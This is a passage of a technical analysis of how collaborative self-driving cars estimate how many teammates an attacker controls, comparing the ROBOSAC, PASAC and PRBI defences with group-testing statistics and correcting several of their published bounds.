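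Suppose the teammates are A, B, C, D and E, and an attacker controls A and B. The car tests all five, then A, B, C and E, then A, C and D, and finds each group contaminated. It then tests C and E, which are clean, so the estimate drops from 5 to 3 and the car stops testing pairs and single teammates. It now alternates between groups of four and groups of three. If the sixth group of three it tests is C, D and E, the only clean group of that size, the estimate drops to the correct value of 2 after 14 probes in total.

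The car can't stop yet because it has tried only six groups of four and the cap is nine. It tries three more, all contaminated, and finishes after 17 probes. At five probes per frame, its estimate is already right in the third frame, but it can't settle on it until the fourth. In the meantime, it can use the clean groups it has already found.

### The experiment

Li and colleagues tested the estimator on V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset of lidar scans from several vehicles at the same intersection. They used one scene of 100 frames with six vehicles, treated one vehicle as the ego car, and allowed five probes per frame. They repeated the test ten times for each number of attackers. The last column of the table gives the average number of probes the procedure should need if probes never err. This column isn't from their paper, but is calculated from the share of groups of each size that are clean.

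| Compromised, out of 5 | True η | Average η̂ | Runs exactly right | Frame of last change | Probes used | Probes expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 9 of 10 | 0.8 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 9 of 10 | 2.1 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 10 of 10 | 3.1 | 37.9 | 40.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 10 of 10 | 1.3 | 59 | 61.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 77 | 77 |

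Nine of the ten runs that averaged 0.22 were correct, so the tenth must have given 0.4, which is one attacker too many. The average of 0.42 also reflects a single run that was too high by one attacker. The estimate was exact in the other 58 runs.

Li and colleagues describe the frame column as the time needed to reach the final estimate, and conclude that the car can find the ratio within the first few frames. But the column seems to record when the estimate last changed, not when the car finished probing. With five attackers the figure is zero, even though the car used all 77 probes, because the procedure starts from η̂ = 1 and never changes that estimate. At five probes per frame, 77 probes take 16 frames, or about three seconds at the dataset's five frames a second. With two attackers, the average of 20.5 probes takes about one second.

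Ten runs are also too few to measure a success rate well. Nine successes out of ten are consistent, at the 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from 56% to 99.7%. All the runs used one car at one simulated intersection. Hu and colleagues, who propose a competing method, ran ROBOSAC on DAIR-V2X, a dataset of real recordings. Average precision there was 59.4 with no attack. Under attack it fell to 36.6, and ROBOSAC raised it only to 42.2. These figures measure the whole defence rather than the estimate, but they suggest that results from V2X-Sim may not carry over to real roads.

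Later comparisons tend to leave out the probes needed to estimate η. Hu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both compare their methods with ROBOSAC's averages of 4.7 to 10.4 draws per frame, which apply when η is already known. Estimating η in the same team took 8 to 59 probes when one to four teammates were hostile.

### Why the caps are too low

Like the formula for s, the formula for N treats draws as independent, which is a poor approximation for a team of five. With one attacker among five, the formula gives a 0.8^4, or 41%, chance that a group of four is clean. The actual chance is 20%, because the group is clean only if the one teammate left out is the attacker. Nine attempts therefore find a clean group with probability 1 − 0.8^9, or 87%, instead of the intended 99%. With two attackers, only one of the ten possible groups of three is clean, and 19 attempts find it 86% of the time.

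Li and colleagues' measurements support this correction, though they don't make it themselves. In a separate experiment, they let the ego car keep drawing groups until it found a clean one, and recorded how many draws this took and how often that number stayed within the cap. The next table covers the cases where the group had to include every honest teammate.

| Compromised | Group size | Average draws, by the formula | Average draws, exact | Average draws, measured | Success within cap, exact | Success within cap, measured |
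|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.4 | 5 | 4.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.6 | 10 | 10.36 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 | 10 | 8.29 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two averages are about twice what the formula implies and close to the exact values, which settles the matter. This probably also explains why the estimator was wrong once in ten runs with one attacker and once in ten with two. With an exact success rate of about 87%, one failure in ten is unsurprising, although ten runs alone couldn't have established that rate.

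The error goes back to RANSAC's 1981 formula, which Schönberger, Larsson and Pollefeys (2025) show, in *Fixing the RANSAC Stopping Criterion*, always overstates the chance of a clean sample and so stops the search too early. They looked at 22 open-source projects that use RANSAC and found the correct probability in only two. In computer vision the error often does little harm, because a typical sample has two to seven points out of hundreds. When they estimated camera positions from 1,000 points, the correction made almost no difference, but with only 20 points it improved accuracy by about 10% on one of the tasks.

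ROBOSAC's estimator applies the formula where it is least accurate. Removing one honest teammate from the pool matters most when the car needs all the honest ones, and the estimator sets each cap at that group size. The formula doesn't include the team size n, so it gives an answer even when the car needs more honest teammates than the team has. For five honest teammates at η = 0.2, it gives 12 draws, although a team of five with one attacker has only four honest teammates.

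The fix is to replace (1 − η)^s with C(n − f, s)/C(n, s), the exact chance of a clean sample given in the previous section. The caps for five teammates then become 1, 21, 44, 44 and 21, and the most probes the car could need rises from 77 to 131.

Many of those probes would be repeats, because the car draws each new group without regard to the ones it has already tested. There are only 31 different groups: the full team, five foursomes, ten trios, ten pairs and five single teammates. If probes don't err, a car that tested no group twice would find the exact count in at most 31 probes, with certainty instead of 99% confidence. Fischler and Bolles were similarly willing to try all 21 pairs of their seven points because they had so little data.

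Testing each teammate alone takes five probes. Li and colleagues reject this option as "not scalable", but in their experiment random groups needed fewer probes only when nobody was hostile. The car can keep that advantage by testing all five together first and testing them one by one only if the result is contaminated, as Dorfman proposed for blood samples. This takes at most six probes.

### Which way the errors go

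If no probe ever misses an attack, the estimate f̂ can't be too low. Every clean group is then honest, so the bound f ≤ n − s always holds, and unlucky draws can only leave f̂ above f. The estimate starts at five and falls with each larger clean group, so a car that acts on it before probing ends trusts too few teammates rather than too many.

False alarms also raise the estimate, because they make honest groups look contaminated. The procedure is especially sensitive to them when no teammate is hostile. It tests the full team only once, so a single false alarm on that first probe permanently rules out f̂ = 0. False alarms can also be systematic. If the test keeps flagging an honest car because it sees more than the ego car does, the estimator will count that car as an attacker.

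Misses are more dangerous than false alarms because a single contaminated group that passes as clean can lower the estimate below f, and the procedure never retests that group. The retrospect step protects against overestimates but also gives the attacker more chances to go undetected. With three attackers among five teammates, every group of three or more contains at least one, and the car tests up to 1 + 9 + 19 = 29 such groups. If each probe independently misses 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of the 29 passes as clean is 1 − 0.95^29, or 77%.

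| Compromised, out of 5 | Probes on groups too large to be clean | Chance of an underestimate if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10 | 40% |
| 3 | 29 | 77% |
| 4 | 56 | 94% |
| 5 | 77 | 98% |

A miss rate just under 5%, which Hu and colleagues consider achievable in practice, is therefore much too high for this procedure. With three attackers, β would have to be below 0.2% to keep the chance of an underestimate below 5%.

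Raising the caps to their exact values makes this problem worse. With two attackers, the car would test 22 oversized groups instead of 10, and the chance of an underestimate would rise from 40% to 68%. Testing each group only once reduces both kinds of error. The car then tests six oversized groups, with a 26% chance of an underestimate, and overlooks the clean trio only if a false alarm hides it. These figures assume that misses are independent. If the same attacker always escapes detection in the same scene, the result depends less on the number of attempts and more on which attacker it is.

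The experiment seems to have had no misses. Over all the runs, the car would have tested about 1,730 groups that were too large to be clean, and it never underestimated the fraction of compromised teammates. If the outcomes were independent, that would put the miss rate below 0.2%. But the attacks Li and colleagues used are easy to notice because they cause many false detections at once.

Raising the threshold ε reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Li and colleagues varied it in a test with one attacker, groups of three and at most seven draws. The success rate was 96% at ε = 0.1, 100% at 0.3 and 87% at 0.5. The drop at 0.5 probably occurs because a loose threshold accepts contaminated groups. A few such mistakes may be tolerable when drawing a single group of three teammates, but they accumulate over the dozens of probes that the estimator uses.

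### Larger teams

Everything so far concerns five teammates. In larger teams the number of possible groups grows very quickly, but only one group contains exactly the honest teammates. The table shows how many draws the car needs to find that group with 99% confidence, and how often it would find it within the caps from ROBOSAC's formula.

| Teammates | Compromised | Cap by the formula | Chance that the cap is enough | Draws needed for 99% |
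|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 19 | 86% | 44 |
| 10 | 2 | 26 | 44% | 205 |
| 10 | 5 | 146 | 44% | 1,159 |
| 20 | 2 | 29 | 14% | 873 |
| 20 | 5 | 343 | 2% | about 71,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 4,714 | 2.5% | about 850,000 |

With 10 attackers among 20 teammates, only one of the 184,756 possible groups of ten has no attackers. At 27 milliseconds per probe, testing 850,000 randomly drawn groups takes more than six hours. Testing the 20 teammates one at a time takes about half a second.

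Despite the 2.5% figure, the estimate would usually be off by only one or two attackers. Clean groups of nine and eight are more common than the single clean group of ten, so the car would usually find one of those and estimate 11 or 12 attackers, most likely 12. An error of two may be acceptable for some purposes, but to reach that answer the car would first have to use up the caps for every larger group size, which takes more than 18,000 probes.

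The procedure needs this many tests partly because it identifies the attackers as well as counting them. The largest clean group contains every honest teammate, so the teammates outside it are the compromised ones. The car therefore misses the reduction in tests that pooling can offer when only a count is needed.

It also chooses its groups badly for this purpose. A probe provides the most information when it is about equally likely to be clean or contaminated. If half of 20 teammates are hostile, testing a single teammate meets this condition, but a random group of ten is almost certain to be contaminated, so the car learns almost nothing from testing it. Later methods, such as PASAC from Hu and colleagues and PRBI from Yu and colleagues, split the team into parts and use earlier results to decide what to test next.

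### What the estimate takes for granted

Li and colleagues assume that the compromised fraction η stays fixed, and acknowledge that in practice it may not. They hold it constant both for teams whose members stay the same and for teams whose members change. The estimator needs a fixed η because it adds up attempts over many frames. Once it has found a clean group of four, it never tests another group of that size. If an attacker takes over one of those four cars a second later, f̂ stays at 1.

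They also assume that the ego car's view is reliable. An obstructed or manipulated sensor would make honest groups disagree with the ego car, so the estimate would rise towards five out of five. Hu and colleagues list the same weakness for their method, which also uses the ego car as its reference. Li and colleagues tried comparing each result with the previous frame's output instead, mainly to save computation. In a test with a known η, this raised the speed from 14.2 to 19.2 frames per second but lowered the success rate from 98% to 85%. Yu and colleagues' method relies on the same kind of comparison.

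The last assumption is that an attack visibly changes the output. In 2023, Li and colleagues recognised that someone might design perturbations with subtle effects, but wrote that they knew of no such attacks. Invented objects come close to such an attack, and ROBOSAC mostly missed them in later tests by Liu and colleagues. If attackers were that hard to detect, the first probe of all five teammates would usually find no attack, and the procedure would stop with f̂ = 0 however many of the five were hostile.

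## Splitting the team and testing the parts

ROBOSAC's estimator waits for one large clean group and ignores how often groups of each size come out contaminated. That share is evidence too. Suppose a fraction η of a large population is compromised and each probe covers s agents drawn at random. A probe then comes out clean with probability (1 − η)^s, so if a share x of the probes come out contaminated, the estimate is

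η̂ = 1 − (1 − x)^(1/s).

Thompson published this estimator in 1962 to estimate the share of insects in a wild population that carry a disease. *Group testing as a strategy for COVID-19 epidemiological monitoring and community surveillance* uses the same formula to estimate the share of people infected and adds a confidence interval.

Suppose a server with many thousands of clients tests 20 random groups of ten, and eight groups test as contaminated. The estimated fraction of compromised clients is 1 − 0.6^(1/10), or 5.0%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Testing 20 clients individually would give a standard error of 4.9 points, and matching the precision of the group tests would take about 158 individual tests.

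The advantage shrinks as attackers become more common. *Estimating viral prevalence with data fusion for adaptive two‐phase pooled sampling* gives the example of pools of ten at a prevalence of 50%, which test positive 99.9% of the time, so the results can't distinguish 50% from anything higher. Smaller pools avoid this problem but save fewer tests. When 40% of a large population is compromised, pools of three are best, but they reduce the standard error by only about a fifth compared with single tests.

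The formula also tends to overestimate. *Confidence Intervals for a Proportion Estimated From Pooled Samples* (Biggerstaff and Hepworth, 2026) describes corrections for this bias. For 108 mosquitoes in 14 pools, two of them positive for West Nile virus, the correction lowers the estimate from 18.9 infected per thousand to 18.1. The bias is much larger for a defender with seven probes. If η is 40% and each probe covers three agents, all seven probes come out contaminated 18% of the time, and the formula then returns 100%. The average estimate is 49%, compared with the true value of 40%.

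Test errors complicate the estimate further, because the right correction depends on how they arise. If α and β apply to each group as a whole, the corrected estimate is

η̂ = 1 − [(1 − β − x)/(1 − α − β)]^(1/s).

*Improved Confidence Intervals of a Small Probability from Pooled Testing with Misclassification* instead models a pool that tests positive whenever any member would have tested positive alone. Larger groups therefore produce more false alarms. If the false alarm rate is 5% per agent, a group of ten honest agents tests positive 40% of the time. With both error rates at 5%, the server's eight positive groups out of 20 imply that 4.8% of clients are compromised under the first model and none under the second. The second model is more accurate if individual honest agents can look suspicious, such as a car that sees more than the ego car.

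### How many tests a rough count takes

To choose a good group size, the tester needs a rough idea of η, the quantity it is trying to estimate. It can find the right scale quickly if it can choose each group after seeing earlier results. When each agent joins a group with probability 1/2^j, the group is usually contaminated if 2^j is well below f and usually clean if 2^j is well above it. For a server with 10,000 clients, a binary search over the roughly 14 possible values of j takes about four steps, each repeated a few times because the groups are random.

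This kind of search is why a rough count needs only on the order of log log f tests. Falahatgar, Jafarpour and colleagues (2016) gave such an algorithm, with a small chance of error, in *Estimating the number of defectives with group testing*. *Adaptive Group Testing Algorithms to Estimate the Number of Defectives* (2017) improves on it and proves that its own algorithm uses the fewest tests possible for a fixed accuracy. Guaranteeing a correct count takes about as many tests as finding every compromised agent.

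Once the search has found the right scale, most of the remaining probes go toward making the estimate more precise. With error-free tests and the best group size, N further probes give a relative standard error of about 1.24/√N when η is small. Seven probes give a standard error of 47% of the estimate, and reducing it to 10% takes about 155. These numbers don't depend on population size, so pooled counting is attractive for a server with a million clients but of little use to a car with five teammates.

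Counting takes more tests when the tests are noisy. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (2021) proves that estimating the count to within a factor of two takes on the order of log f · log n tests on average, with a failure probability that shrinks as n grows. The paper describes its method as simple and probably improvable, and notes that earlier results on counting with noisy tests are very limited.

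### PASAC: halving the team

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *CP-Guard*, proposed PASAC (probability-agnostic sample consensus), which needs no advance estimate of η. CP-uniGuard, their later system, uses it too. The ego agent first computes a result from its own sensors and then proceeds as follows:

1. Split the teammates at random into two halves, fuse each half's features with the ego agent's own, and compare each result with the ego agent's view.
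2. Accept every member of a clean half.
3. Split a contaminated half again and repeat. A teammate that comes out contaminated when tested alone counts as compromised.

The search can stop early, once it has found a preset number of honest teammates. The number of teammates it hasn't accepted is then only an upper limit on f. A full run labels every teammate, and counting the labels gives f̂.

PASAC first splits five teammates into a pair and a trio. If the trio is contaminated, PASAC splits it into a single teammate and a pair. Every contaminated group of two or more requires two further probes, so the expected number of probes is easy to calculate if the tests are error-free.

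| Compromised, out of 5 | Average probes, measured | Range, measured | Average probes, calculated | Testing one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.79 | 4–6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.60 | 4–8 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.59 | 6–8 | 7.6 | 5 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

The averages Hu and colleagues measured on the simulated V2X-Sim data match the calculated ones almost exactly, so the tests must have made very few errors. But testing the five teammates one by one always takes five probes, so PASAC saves probes only if at most one teammate is hostile. Hu and colleagues write that PASAC consistently needs fewer probes than one-by-one testing when the ratio is unknown, but their averages contradict this for a team of this size. Their timings also contradict it. Finding the malicious agent among five took 1.71 seconds with PASAC and 1.55 seconds one by one, and PASAC was also slightly slower with three and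 four agents.

### PASAC's guarantees in larger teams

Halving should work better in large teams with few attackers, and CP-uniGuard proves that PASAC never needs more than 2f⌈log₂ n⌉ + (n − f) probes. But this bound can't show that halving saves probes, because whenever there is at least one attacker, it exceeds the n probes needed to test each agent individually by f(2⌈log₂ n⌉ − 1).

The error is in the proof, which counts one probe for every honest agent. PASAC doesn't test the members of a clean group individually, so most honest agents don't need their own probe. Without those extra probes, the bound is 2f⌈log₂ n⌉, because each of the f attackers can contaminate at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ groups that PASAC has to split, and each split takes two probes. The corrected bound shows that PASAC needs fewer probes than testing every agent individually when there are few attackers. For 100 agents, the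 bound stays below 100 probes with up to seven attackers.

| Agents | Compromised | Published bound | Corrected bound | Average probes, error-free tests | Least any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 15 | 12 | 6.6 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 | 38 | 20 | 14.0 | 8 |
| 20 | 5 | 65 | 50 | 24.4 | 14 |
| 100 | 1 | 113 | 14 | 13.4 | 7 |
| 100 | 10 | 230 | 140 | 73.3 | 44 |
| 100 | 20 | 360 | 280 | 111.9 | 69 |

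The last column comes from counting the possible sets of attackers when f is known, since N probes can distinguish at most 2^N sets. On average, PASAC beats one-by-one testing for up to three attackers among 20 agents and about 16 among 100.

CP-Guard reports lower but inconsistent figures for 100 agents. The same sentence gives an average of around ten probes per attacker and a mean below five. No method can find one attacker among 100 in fewer than 6.6 yes-or-no tests on average, so the mean below five can only describe runs that stopped early.

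Some methods split the team more efficiently than PASAC. *Adaptive Group Testing Algorithms to Estimate the Number of Defectives* cites the standard bound on the probes needed to find all f compromised agents among n, which is f log₂(n/f) plus a small multiple of f. For ten attackers among 100 agents, the main term is 33 probes. Methods that reach this bound start with groups small enough to have a fair chance of being clean, or about six agents in this case. PASAC starts with two groups of 50, and both are contaminated 99.9% of the time, so the defender learns almost nothing from the first two probes. To choose a better starting size, the defender needs a rough estimate of f, which could come from probing a few random pools.

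According to Aldridge and colleagues, when more than about 37% of members are compromised, no splitting method is more efficient at identifying them than testing one by one. Two attackers in a team of five (40%) exceed that threshold.

CP-uniGuard also bounds the chance of misclassification by (α + β)f⌈log₂ n⌉, and the paper says that α + β below 0.01 keeps this under about 2% for up to 100 agents and ten attackers. But with those numbers the formula gives 0.01 × 10 × 7 = 0.7, or 70%. If α and β are 0.5% each and errors are independent, the true chance of at least one error in 73 probes is about 31%, which is lower than the bound but still far above 2%. To bring the bound down to 2%, α + β would have to be below 0.03%.

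When an honest group triggers a false alarm, PASAC splits it and tests the parts, so later probes can correct the mistake. If a group containing an attacker passes, however, PASAC accepts the whole group and never tests it again, so the miss is final. At β = 5% with two attackers among five teammates, PASAC has about a 20% chance of missing at least one attacker. ROBOSAC's estimator has a 40% chance of an underestimate in the same situation, and testing one by one has a 10% chance. With three attackers, the figures are 26% for PASAC, 77% for ROBOSAC's estimator and 14% for one-by-one testing. One-by-one testing does best because it gives each attacker only one opportunity to pass.

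### What PASAC counts as agreement

CP-uniGuard compares detections with a consistency score between 0 and 1. It matches each box in the ego agent's own view with a box in the fused result and gives the pair a mismatch of

[max(p − p′, 0) + φ(1 − IoU)] / (1 + φ),

where p and p′ are the detector's confidence in the two boxes, IoU is the share of their combined area that overlaps, and φ is a weight. The score is one minus the average mismatch, first within each class of object and then across classes. Scores near 1 mean agreement. (The published pseudocode reverses the comparison for single agents, so that it would accept the hostile ones, but the good detection results suggest a slip in print.)

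The average covers only the ego agent's own boxes, so an extra box in the fused result doesn't change it. This removes one source of false alarms, since an honest teammate can reveal a pedestrian behind a truck without looking hostile. However, an attacker can also invent a pedestrian there without being detected by this measure. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a version of this weakness, in which several attackers agree on a false object in the ego agent's blind spot, but under the formula a single attacker could do the same.

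Map accuracy under attack depends heavily on the score threshold. CP-Guard used a fixed threshold and measured accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100. Accuracy was 40.5 with honest collaboration and 37.1 for the ego car alone. Under attack, a threshold of 0.08 gave 39.3. At 0.02, the ego car accepted the attacker and accuracy fell to 26.0. At 0.15, it rejected so many honest teammates that accuracy was 37.5, barely better than without collaboration.

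CP-uniGuard adjusts the threshold as it runs. It keeps two lists of recent scores, one from groups it classified as clean and one from groups it classified as contaminated. It takes a percentile from each list, averages the two and smooths the result over time. In experiments, the threshold settled near 0.4 from a wide range of starting values. Under one common attack on V2X-Sim, average precision was 80.4 with CP-uniGuard and 77.9 with ROBOSAC, compared with 81.8 with no attack. On the real recordings of DAIR-V2X, CP-uniGuard reached 58.3 out of a possible 59.4, while ROBOSAC reached 42.2.

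The accompanying theorem, that this threshold keeps false alarms below α and misses below β, doesn't hold as written. For α = β = 0.05, it uses the 95th percentile of clean scores and the 5th percentile of contaminated ones, and a threshold between those values could reject nearly all clean groups. The proof would work with the percentiles exchanged, provided the 5th percentile of clean scores is above the 95th percentile of contaminated ones. It would still assume that the scores in both lists are labelled correctly, but the labels come from the test itself, so each miss adds a contaminated score to the clean list.

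### PRBI: the previous frame as reference

ROBOSAC and PASAC assume the ego car is uncompromised. PRBI (pseudo-random Bayesian inference), the method from Yu and colleagues that compares each frame with the previous one, includes the ego car among the agents that may be compromised, so for PRBI n counts it too.

PRBI compares two frames by dividing the number of matching boxes by the number of distinct boxes across both. It raises an alarm when the result falls below 0.35, just above the level that attacked frames rarely exceed. During an alarm, it splits the cars into two groups, fuses each group's features separately, and compares both results with the last trusted frame. This takes two probes per frame regardless of the number of cars.

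The gap between 0.3 under attack and 0.8 in normal driving may be narrower for small groups, because Yu and colleagues measured the 0.8 between comparable sets of detections. A small group may see far fewer objects than the whole team saw a moment earlier. If the reference frame contains 20 objects and one honest car detects six of them, the similarity is 6/20 = 0.3, which counts as contaminated. The test can also miss a real attack. If an attacker hides one of the 20 objects, the similarity is 0.95, so the test passes. Yu and colleagues consider misses tolerable because an attack that barely changes the output does little harm. That isn't always true on a road, where the hidden object may be an oncoming car.

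### A count from the share of clean results

PRBI's formula for the number of attackers treats each group as a coin-toss pool, which is free of attackers with probability (1/2)^f. Taking the logarithm gives

m = log₂(1 / share of clean results),

where m is the running estimate of f. Each car gets one result per frame, clean or contaminated, depending on its group. The share is the number of clean results so far divided by n times the number of frames tested.

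This formula would be wrong for truly random splits, because an attacker's car never gets a clean result and the expected share is therefore (1 − f/n)(1/2)^f. With two attackers among five cars, the share is 0.15 and m is 2.7. With four attackers, m is 6.3, which is more than the total number of cars. When Yu and colleagues checked the probability by simulating random splits, they avoided this bias by counting clean groups instead of cars with clean results. The observed share took between 21 and 40 frames to settle.

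PRBI itself converges much faster than random splitting because it ranks the cars by an estimated probability of being honest, which stays at zero until a car has been in a clean group. It puts the ⌊m⌋ (m rounded down) cars with the lowest estimates in one group and the rest in the other.

Suppose the cars are A to E, attackers control A and B, the tests make no errors, and the program orders tied cars alphabetically. The estimate starts at n − 1 = 4.

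| Frame | Suspects | The rest | Are the rest clean? | Clean results so far | New m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | E | yes | 1 of 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | A, B | C, D, E | yes | 4 of 10 | 1.32 |
| 3 | A | B, C, D, E | no | 4 of 15 | 1.91 |
| 4 | A | B, C, D, E | no | 4 of 20 | 2.32 |
| 5 | A, B | C, D, E | yes | 7 of 25 | 1.84 |
| 6 | A | B, C, D, E | no | 7 of 30 | 2.10 |
| 7 | A, B | C, D, E | yes | 10 of 35 | 1.81 |

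When ⌊m⌋ is 1, attacker B is among the rest, neither group is clean, and m rises. When ⌊m⌋ reaches 2, the rest are clean and m falls. The estimate therefore hovers around 2.

This feedback makes m converge to f, and the probability of a clean random split has no role in it. For m to stay near 2, a quarter of all results must be clean. Each successful grouping gives clean results to three of the five cars, so the grouping must succeed in five frames out of twelve, and the rule adjusts the groups until that happens. If PRBI used base-3 logarithms, the share of clean results would settle at a ninth instead of a quarter, and m would still hover around 2.

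Rounding down matters for the same reason. The estimate m settles where the suspect group grows from f − 1 cars to f. This happens at m = f if m is rounded down, at f − 0.5 if it is rounded to the nearest whole number, and at f − 1 if it is rounded up. Yu and colleagues prove this and confirm it in simulations with six cars. When one car was an attacker and m was rounded up, m settled at about 0.26.

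The final answer needs a different rounding rule because m fluctuates above and below f, and rounding it down at frame 5 would give one attacker instead of two. The pseudocode from Yu and colleagues rounds m to the nearest whole number when it lists the attackers, but the main text rounds down at this step too.

### When the ranking is wrong

Yu and colleagues prove that m moves towards f in every frame, but the proof assumes that a large enough suspect group contains all the attackers, which may be false early on. Suppose attackers control B and D instead, with ties still broken alphabetically. Frame 1 clears E, as before. Frame 2 puts A and B in one group and C, D and E in the other, and both are contaminated. In frames 3 and 4, the suspects are A, B and C, and both groups are contaminated again. After frame 4, m has risen to its maximum of 4 and A and C have never been in a clean group,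 so PRBI would report four attackers when there are two.

Breaking ties at random would make such a run less likely, but the published algorithm doesn't specify how to order cars with equal probabilities. According to the theorem, convergence is monotonic, but m overshoots in both directions even in the successful example.

PRBI stops when two conditions are met. A t-test must find no statistically significant difference between the current estimate and the average of recent ones, and the current estimate must equal the number of cars that have never been in a clean group. The t-test is a weak safeguard because it can easily miss a difference when there is little data. With two past estimates and a significance level of 0.01, the difference must exceed 64 standard errors to count as significant. A lower significance level therefore makes PRBI stop sooner. With four attackers among five cars,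 it took 10.0 frames at a level of 0.20 and 4.3 at 0.01.

The second condition matters most, but it doesn't prevent the error with B and D. After frame 4 in that example, the estimate is 4 and exactly four cars have never been in a clean group, so PRBI stops with the wrong answer.

### PRBI's results

Yu and colleagues tested PRBI on five scenes of 100 frames each from V2X-Sim, using five cars. It identified every attacker in every setting. It wrongly flagged no honest cars when there were one, three or four attackers. With two attackers, it flagged 6% of honest cars, and between 4% and 11% under other settings of the stopping test. They explain that the estimate sometimes stabilised before every honest car had been in a clean group, as in the example with B and D. If the 6% is a share of the three honest cars in each run, about 18% of runs overestimated f by one.

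Changing the alarm threshold from 0.30 to 0.50 made little difference. In a separate test, the attackers sent false features only every third or every fifth frame, and PRBI again identified every attacker without flagging an honest car. PRBI splits the team only in frames that trigger the alarm, so the other frames don't give the attackers clean results. This works only if they attack at some point while PRBI is running.

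PRBI is much slower in larger teams. With twenty cars it took up to 500 frames, or 100 seconds at five frames a second. The delay comes from the logarithm. If ten of the twenty cars are hostile, m can't reach 10 until only one result in 1,024 is clean. A single successful grouping gives ten clean results, so reaching that ratio takes at least 512 frames. But that grouping has already cleared all ten honest cars, so counting the cars that have never been in a clean group would give the right answer immediately.

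PRBI also assumes that its first frame is entirely correct. A car that arrives at a junction where attackers are already active would use a corrupted frame as its reference. Honest groups would then disagree with the reference, and the estimate would rise towards n − 1. The ego car could take its first frame from its own sensors alone, but it would have to trust itself, which PRBI is designed to avoid. This weakness matters most for an estimate made in the first few rounds, when the car has no earlier frames to use instead.

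### Does ROBOSAC need a known ratio?

ROBOSAC needs the ratio of attackers to choose how many teammates to draw, but its own estimator can supply that ratio. CP-Guard and CP-uniGuard nevertheless criticise ROBOSAC for requiring the attackers' prior probabilities, and Yu and colleagues similarly say that sampling defences rely on prior knowledge of the attack. CP-uniGuard does test ROBOSAC without a known ratio, and reports that its efficiency drops sharply.

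The criticism would be fairer if it concerned the number of probes. PRBI's headline figure of 2.5 probes per frame isn't directly comparable with 6.7 for PASAC and 7.1 for ROBOSAC, because the three figures count different things. ROBOSAC's leaves out the probes needed to estimate the ratio, PASAC's covers a complete search, and PRBI's covers one frame of a search that takes several. The next table gives the total number of probes each method needs to estimate f. PRBI's totals are the average number of frames multiplied by the average number of probes per frame.

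| Compromised, out of 5 | ROBOSAC's estimator | PASAC, full run | PRBI | PRBI, frames | One by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 3 | 37.9 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 5 |
| 4 | 59 | 8.0 | 12.2 | 4.3 | 5 |

Both newer methods need far fewer probes than ROBOSAC's estimator, especially when most of the team is hostile, but they don't improve much on testing five agents one by one, which fits within the seven probes that Li and colleagues' hardware allows in a single frame. PRBI could also test agents one by one. An ego car that doesn't trust its own sensors could compare each car's detections with the previous frame, although this would raise more false alarms because a single car sees fewer of the reference objects than a group does.

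## Attackers who hide during probing, and numbers that change afterwards

The methods so far assume that a compromised agent misbehaves when the defender tests it. If it does, more probes bring the estimate closer to f. But if the attacker compromises four of a team's twenty agents and keeps them dormant until next week, even a perfect test of the whole team today gives f̂ = 0, however many times the defender repeats it.

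The Rogan–Gladen correction can't account for compromised agents that stay dormant during probing. A dormant agent triggers the test as often as an honest one, so the test's miss rate is β = 1 − α. The correction divides by 1 − α − β, which is then zero. The expected rate of contaminated results is α for every value of η.

### Agents that misbehave only sometimes

Let q now be the probability that a compromised agent misbehaves in any one round, independently of the other rounds. If an error-free test covers every agent in every round, it detects a given compromised agent within r rounds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^r.

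| Misbehaves in a round (q) | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | Rounds for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% | 99% | 14 |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 299 |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | never |

The formula is the one for clean samples from a large population, with rounds in place of agents.

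If all compromised agents share the same q, the defender can estimate it from how often the exposed ones misbehaved, then use it to estimate the total number compromised. With q = 0.2 and five rounds, an exposed agent misbehaves in 1.5 rounds on average, and the defender exposes about 67% of the compromised agents, so two exposed agents suggest three in total. This method fails if some compromised agents are active and others dormant, because the dormant ones don't misbehave during probing, and the attacker chooses how many are dormant.

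False alarms slow the process further. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, an honest agent has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once in 20 rounds, so the defender has to compare how often agents are flagged instead of acting on a single result. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) describes a federated-learning system that gives each of 1,000 nodes a reputation score, a moving average of its behaviour. A fifth of the nodes were unreliable, with a failure rate of 40%. Their scores took about 50 rounds to separate from those of honest nodes, and until then weighting updates by reputation worked about as well as plain averaging. By the formula above, 95% of such nodes fail at least once within six rounds, so much of the delay probably comes from how slowly the moving average changes.

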